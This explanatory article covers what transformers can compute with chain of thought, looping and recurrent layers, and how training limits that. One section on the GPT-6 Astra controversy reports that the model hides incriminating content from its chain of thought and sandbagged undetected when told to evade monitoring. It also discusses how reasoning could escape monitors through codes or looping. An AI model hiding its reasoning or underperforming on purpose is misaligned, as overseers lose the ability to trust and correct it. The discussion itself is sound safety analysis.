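The looped model does more computation overall. It applies 89 layers to each of 1,024 positions, for about 91,000 layer updates, while a chain-of-thought model with eight layers would make about 16,000, including those for reading the input. But about 8,200 of the chain-of-thought model's updates must happen one after another, compared with 89 for the looped model. Xu and Sato (2026) argue in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that running one loop and generating one token take comparable time on modern hardware. Generating a token leaves processors waiting for data from memory, while a loop over the whole text keeps them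 busy.

Looping also solves graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path joins two points. After the first repeat, the model has recorded every pair of points joined by a path of at most two links. Each later repeat doubles that limit by checking every possible midpoint k for every pair i and j. This takes one padding token for each combination of i, k and j. A graph with 1,024 points therefore needs only ten repeats and 38 layers, but more than a billion padding tokens. The proof shows that the problem needs little depth, but it doesn't give a practical method for large graphs.

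A transformer can solve P-complete problems with a chain of thought of polynomial length. Repeating its layers a number of times that grows only as a power of log n probably isn't enough, because if it were, every problem in P would have a fast parallel solution, which most theorists doubt.

### Depth, width and short inputs

To see whether depth matters this much in practice, Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers, without loops, on a task as hard as the five-object problem. Each input was a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and the model had to give the combined result after each one. The researchers recorded how far into a sequence, n, each model could get with at least 95% accuracy. They varied either the number of layers d or the width w, which is the size of the vector at each position, and fitted a line to the best results:

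d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

An r² of 1 is a perfect fit. By these formulas, doubling the length requires about five more layers, while doubling the width adds about seven rearrangements. A model with six layers and width 512 can handle about 23 rearrangements. Doubling its width raises this to 30, and quadrupling its depth raises it to about 310. The width formula is based on only four widths, so its exact numbers are uncertain, but the difference between the effects of depth and width is large.

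The same theory shows how far a fixed number of layers can go. A transformer built for inputs of length n needs at most 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers to recognise a regular language, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 32 layers, as in some small open models, are enough for about 64 symbols, and 80 layers for about 260,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, because it leaves out the rounding.)

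This weakens the practical case for chain of thought on state tracking. In principle, an 80-layer model could follow five objects through hundreds of thousands of swaps in a single pass. The theorem still implies that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, the model fails on some longer list, but few users would supply a list that long. However, the calculation assumes that the model devotes its layers to this one task, and it doesn't extend to P-complete problems, for which nobody knows a comparably shallow method.

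### Chain of thought and latent thought

Looping is one form of what Xu and Sato call latent thought, in which a model reasons by passing vectors instead of words from one step to the next. Another is Coconut, which feeds the model's final vector back in as if it were the next token. Xu and Sato compared both with chain of thought using the classes TCᵏ, which are like TC⁰ but allow circuits of depth (log n)ᵏ.

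They proved that (log n)ᵏ steps of latent thought solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while the same number of chain-of-thought tokens solves at most those in TCᵏ⁻¹. A constant-depth circuit can simulate each block of log n tokens, so the whole chain needs only a circuit with depth proportional to the number of blocks. Chains of (log n)² tokens, which the Dagstuhl group had asked about, therefore can't solve anything beyond TC¹. Whether they can solve anything beyond TC⁰ remains open.

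Chain of thought has an advantage over the latent models in the comparison when estimating quantities that are too hard to compute exactly, such as the number of ways to colour a graph. A model using chain of thought can run a randomised algorithm by choosing its tokens at random, while the latent models are deterministic, so the advantage comes from randomness rather than language. The results also allow a different model for each input length, with vectors that grow with the input, so they describe what each method could achieve more than what existing models do.

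### Recurrent networks that can track state

Merrill's other approach is to change the architecture so that it carries a state forward without writing it down. State-space models, also called linear recurrent networks, update their state by the rule

hᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢhᵢ + Bxᵢ

where hᵢ is the state, xᵢ is the next input, and Aᵢ and B are matrices. Because the rule is linear, two updates in a row combine into one update of the same form. A computer can therefore combine them in pairs, as in the tree of swaps, instead of running through the text one token at a time. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function at each step, which lets them track state but prevents this shortcut.

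The matrices Aᵢ determine what a linear network can track. In S4 the matrix never changes, so applying many updates amounts to raising one matrix to a power, which TC0 circuits can do. In Mamba the matrices vary but are diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied separately. The order of these multiplications makes no difference, so Mamba is also limited to TC0.

The modified model that solves the five-object problem uses a different matrix for each swap of boxes, and multiplying these matrices in order gives the current arrangement. The disadvantage is that, for a state of d numbers, a full matrix has d² entries, while a diagonal one has d. Newer designs can recognise regular languages with memory that grows only in proportion to d. In the tutorial, Merrill cited "encouraging signs" from scaling them up, including an extension of the DeltaNet network that improved performance in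 mathematics and coding at seven billion parameters.

Linear recurrent networks have a fixed-size state, so unlike transformers, they can't retrieve an arbitrary token from a long text. The chain-of-thought simulation of a Turing machine depends on this kind of retrieval. Merrill therefore suggested combining recurrent layers, to track state, with at least one attention layer, to retrieve tokens.

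### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that people can read

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that an anonymous source identified the technique as "recurrent depth", another name for looping.

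OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and did not deny that the model used loops. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, reported that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Neither OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nor the training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions loops, so OpenAI's release documents do not confirm how Astra achieves its depth.

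In Merrill's theory, looping a fixed-depth transformer a fixed number of times only makes it deeper. A looped transformer gets beyond TC0 only if the number of loops grows with input length. Doubling the depth can still matter a great deal on inputs of ordinary length. By the formula for regular languages, going from 40 layers to 80 raises the guaranteed length from about 256 symbols to about 260,000.

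The controversy concerned an inference that safety writers draw from the limits on depth, though Merrill does not. If a model can't do long serial reasoning in one pass, it has to write some of that reasoning down, and people can read it. A 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called this a "fragile" opportunity for safety. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki co-wrote the paper, which asked developers to report how well people could monitor their models' reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that chains of thought gave investigators one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

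The theorems support only part of this inference. They show that tokens must carry information from one step to the next, but not that people must be able to understand those tokens. A model could write them in a code that people can't read, or keep a short plan entirely within one forward pass.

Looping weakens the inference further, because the sequential steps no longer have to produce tokens. In the five-object problem, a looped model replaces the 1,025 readable arrangements with ten rounds of changes to vectors. Xu and Sato cite a proof that a looped transformer can do whatever a deterministic chain of thought can in the same number of steps, so even a harder problem doesn't guarantee readable text. Long computations need many steps, but current models put those steps into words only because of how the models are designed.

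OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in a code within ordinary text, and it does not attribute the drop in monitorability to looping.

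The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping is responsible. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* summarises his view that stronger models write shorter chains because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. That could explain the length of Astra's chains, but not its greater ability to control what they contain.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, was also unsure whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*, he was mainly concerned that many more loops would make it impossible to monitor a model through its chain of thought. The theory gives some support to this distinction, because a model with twice the depth still has to write tokens for sufficiently long serial computations, while a model whose loops increase with the difficulty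 of the problem may not.

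## What a transformer can express and what it learns

The theorems so far concern expressibility. They don't address learnability, which is whether training finds suitable parameters. In the conclusion of *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal note that their impossibility results also limit learning, because training can't find parameters that don't exist. But a proof that suitable parameters exist doesn't show that training finds them, so a model may never learn to use its intermediate tokens well.

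The impossibility results rule out only a transformer that solves every case of a problem. Daniel Hsu of Columbia University told Quanta Magazine that there "might be special cases of the problem" that a transformer handles easily. A model may therefore do well on a problem that no transformer solves in general. It may also fail at a problem that a transformer could solve.

### Parity and multiplication

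Parity, the light-switch problem, is in TC0, yet transformers struggle to learn it without a chain of thought. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained a four-layer transformer on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, yet the model's accuracy on its training data was between 49.7% and 59.1% over five runs, little better than guessing.

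They suspect that the obstacle is the one Hahn and Rofin described in 2024. Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so all n bits are critical. For majority, the problem of deciding which symbol is more common, only about √n bits are critical on average. Hahn and Rofin showed that when a function is as sensitive to its input as parity is, the network computing it is also sensitive to its parameters, so a slight change to them ruins a good solution. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes parameters in small steps and has trouble finding such isolated solutions. The transformers in the 2026 study learned majority without difficulty.

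Multiplication is also in TC0. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. It got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers, and a 12-layer model did no better. The team then trained the two-layer network with implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with worked examples and gradually removes the steps. After 13 passes through the data, the model answered every test problem correctly without writing any steps, so the network could express the solution even though standard training had not found it.

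The middle digits caused the trouble. Number the digits of the factors, a and b, from the right, starting at 0, and let r be the carry from the previous column. The running sum for column k is

ĉ_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k−1}

The last digit of ĉ_k goes into the answer, and the remaining digits carry over to the next sum. For 12 × 34, the sums are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which gives 408. With four-digit factors, a middle digit of the answer depends on many products. The successful model computed products of digit pairs in its first layer, stored them at earlier positions, and collected the ones it needed in its second layer. A model trained the standard way learned to predict the three rightmost digits and the leftmost, but never the four in between.

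Bai and colleagues then added a second training objective, which required a linear readout from two attention heads to estimate ĉ_k while the model predicted digit k. This raised accuracy to 99% without any written-out steps in training or testing. The same two-layer transformer failed under one training method and succeeded under two others, so the obstacle was the training. A summary by the UChicago Data Science Institute instead suggests that the original model lacked an architecture for storing intermediate results.

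*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) offers another explanation, which is that writing the digits in a single line separates quantities that the calculation uses together. On a two-dimensional grid of digit products, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

Both successful training methods used intermediate results, one as worked steps and the other as running sums. These results can therefore help a model learn to solve a problem even when it could express the solution without them. Merrill's argument doesn't cover this benefit, so a model's failure without a chain of thought is not by itself evidence for his theorem.

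### Learning to write a chain

Earlier proofs that gradient descent can teach chain of thought covered only problems in TC0. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, gave the first such proof for an NC1-complete problem. Their transformer has one layer with ordinary softmax attention and no positional encodings, which would mark each token's position. It learns to track a state by writing down the result of each action in turn.

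How far a model can generalize beyond the list lengths it was trained on depends on what its chain of thought records. If the chain records the full arrangement of five objects, each change from one recorded arrangement to the next matches exactly one rearrangement. In tasks of this kind, training on short lists is enough for the model to handle much longer ones. If the chain records only which box holds object A, each change in A's position matches 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements. In tasks of this kind, the model's attention is less focused on the relevant part of the input, and the model can handle lists only a constant factor longer than those in training.

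Huang and colleagues showed that self-training can overcome this limit. The model trains on chains of thought it wrote itself, which prepares it for problems twice as long, and then repeats the process. Ten rounds increase the length of the problems it can solve about a thousandfold, up to a maximum fixed in the setup.

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) obtained a more negative result for models with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings. They studied an idealised learner that sees correct chains up to a certain length and picks the simplest transformer that reproduces them all. If a problem lies outside TC0, this learner is not guaranteed to generalise to longer chains. For some choice of test lengths, it keeps failing however long the training examples become.

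This is compatible with the theorem that chains of polynomial length let transformers solve exactly the problems in P. The theorem shows that, for every problem in P, there are parameters with which a transformer writes a correct chain at all lengths. Kraus and colleagues ask whether a learner that sees only short chains will choose such parameters, and their idealised learner doesn't. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction finds exact positions using numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text, but the idealised learner considers only transformers with fixed precision, in which the effect of position depends on the distance between tokens and vanishes beyond a certain distance.

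Two changes to the chain remove the barrier. The first gives each cell of the Turing machine's tape its own label, called a signpost token, so the model can find a cell by matching labels instead of working out its position. The second records changes instead of values. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and becomes 1, then 0, then 1 again. If the chain lists only the values 1, 0, 1, the model has to find the latest entry. If it lists the changes 0→1, 1→0, 0→1, the model can count two changes to 1 and one change away from it, so the cell now holds 1. Counting works the same way at any length, but finding the latest matching entry does not generalise reliably.

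With both changes, the idealised learner can generalise on any problem a Turing machine can solve, and the chain's length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. But the vocabulary has to grow with the problem. Huang and colleagues' proof also uses a growing set of labels, so their positive result doesn't conflict with the barrier. Another way around the barrier, which Kraus and colleagues credit to Jiang and colleagues, is to use custom positional encodings.

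Kraus and colleagues also trained transformers with 25 million parameters by ordinary gradient descent on inputs of up to 30 symbols and tested them on up to 60. On parity, an ordinary chain failed on the longer inputs, but one that recorded changes worked up to 60. On the five-object problem, signposts let the models handle inputs up to about 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well let them handle even longer ones. These gains are modest compared with the unlimited lengths in the theorem, but they suggest that a model trained on short chains may need a well-chosen format to use the sequential power that Merrill and Sabharwal proved possible.

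### Trained models without their chains

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) tests Merrill's claim most directly. The paper addresses Hsu's point by considering how often a model can be right without its chain, instead of whether it can always be right. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can reach on randomly drawn inputs. If someone replaces a model's chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler, the model can't beat the ceiling, however it was trained.

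A constant-depth procedure can't imitate a successful chain of thought either. If a model using chain of thought is right 90% of the time on a task where no constant-depth procedure can exceed 50%, then any such procedure that generates chains must assign some set of chains a probability that differs from the model's by at least 40 percentage points.

One version of the five-object problem uses only the 60 rearrangements, out of 120, that result from an even number of swaps. These form a non-solvable group called A5. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no constant-depth circuit can combine long random lists of them correctly much more often than one time in 60, the rate expected from guessing. The special cases Hsu mentions can therefore make up only a negligible share of the inputs.

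He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on A5 and on two other tasks with 60 possible answers. One is addition modulo 60. The other, A4 × Z5, combines the even rearrangements of four objects with addition modulo 5. Order matters in it, but the group is solvable, so the task is in TC0. These are the results for lists of 128 items:

| Task | In TC0? | Trained with a chain | Same model, chain erased | Trained without a chain |
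|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 60 | Yes | 100% | about 1 in 60 | about 100% |
| A4 × Z5 | Yes | 100% | about 1 in 60 | about 25% |
| A5 | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 100% | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 60 |

Erasing the chain reduced the models to guessing on all three tasks, including the two that a single pass can express. This therefore shows that these models relied on their chains, but not that every transformer must. The models trained without a chain provide better evidence of whether one is necessary. They succeeded on addition and failed on A5, as the theory predicts. On A4 × Z5, they learned only the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order. Since a single pass can express this task, that was a failure of learning.

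The failure on A5 also depended on depth. Even when trained with the correct running result as the target at every position, models without a chain tracked only about the first 8 items with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. This supports Merrill's claim that a fixed number of layers limits sequential work, and agrees with his own experiments on depth. But that limit doesn't explain why accuracy fell to chance when the chain skipped some of the running results, since a four-layer model can combine several items in one pass. The model again seems not to have learned a solution that it could express.

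The researchers also tested open reasoning models on mathematics problems. Replacing the chain with filler and forcing an immediate answer lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 52 to 60 percentage points across four models. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B lost 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling individual tokens lowered it about as much as erasing the whole chain. These models clearly use what their chains contain. But nobody knows the one-pass ceiling for these benchmarks, so the results don't show how many of the problems a differently trained model could solve without a chain.

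### Where the theory predicts failures

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels. At the easiest level, a program sets each variable once. At the second it can overwrite a variable, at the third it can add to a variable's current value, and at the fourth it can swap two variables. The paper proves that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, transformers with logarithmic precision and saturated attention can handle the first three levels in one pass but not the fourth in general.

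The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. The transformers didn't fully learn the hardest level even at these lengths, while recurrent networks of the Gated DeltaNet type did. This agrees with Merrill's account of the two architectures. But expressibility doesn't explain why the transformers also failed to generalise reliably to longer sequences at the easier levels.

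Four recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The limit on a single pass alone can't explain this, because the third level is in TC0 and reasoning models can write intermediate steps. These failures concern how reliably the models carry out a long computation.

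Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do in one pass against the results of training. They treated membership in TC0 as a prediction that a task is easy, which classed 17 of their 19 tasks as easy and two, both about finding paths in graphs, as hard. Their four-layer transformer learned neither of the "hard" tasks and only eight of the 17 "easy" ones, the asymmetry that Merrill and Sabharwal described.

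Even when a prediction of failure is correct, its explanation may be wrong. The small transformers failed to find paths in graphs of just eight points, and limits that apply as inputs keep growing need not matter at that size. Altabaa and colleagues also tested five pretrained language models with reasoning turned off, and the only task these models did reliably was detecting whether a particular item was present. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the largest size tested, 128. Chain of thought clearly helped, but most of these tasks are in TC0, so the improvement doesn't show that chain of thought was necessary in Merrill's sense.

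### Errors that accumulate over a long chain

A model that can write the right kind of chain of thought may still make mistakes in it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave twelve language models puzzles in which they had to turn one arrangement of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles whose shortest solution took 10 swaps, 34% when it took 30, and fewer than 10% when it took more than 50. The point at which accuracy fell below 50% ranged from 19 to 31 swaps across the twelve models.

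They model the chance of an error at step i as ε₀ + ci, so that later steps are riskier. The probability of completing m steps without an error is then at most

exp(−ε₀m − cm(m + 1)/2)

For GPT-4o, the fitted values are ε₀ = 0.02 and c = 0.001. At 22 steps, the exponent is −0.44 − 0.253, or about −0.69, which gives a probability of 50%. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the formula would give about 64%.

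Letting the models call an exact search program raised their accuracy on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps from 17–42% to 76–94%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 solutions of the shortest possible length improved its accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the architecture limits performance because attention becomes less focused as the chain grows, though they acknowledge that one small model and dataset can't settle the question.

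The results of He and colleagues also show that transformers don't inevitably lose track after 20 or 30 steps. Their four-layer transformers used a chain of thought to track 128 steps on A5 with perfect accuracy, although that task is easier in some ways because it has only 60 states and requires no search. *The Deterministic Horizon* therefore concerns the reliability of particular models, all from 2025 or earlier. These models' errors limit how much a long chain helps in practice, but they don't affect Merrill's argument that some problems need one.
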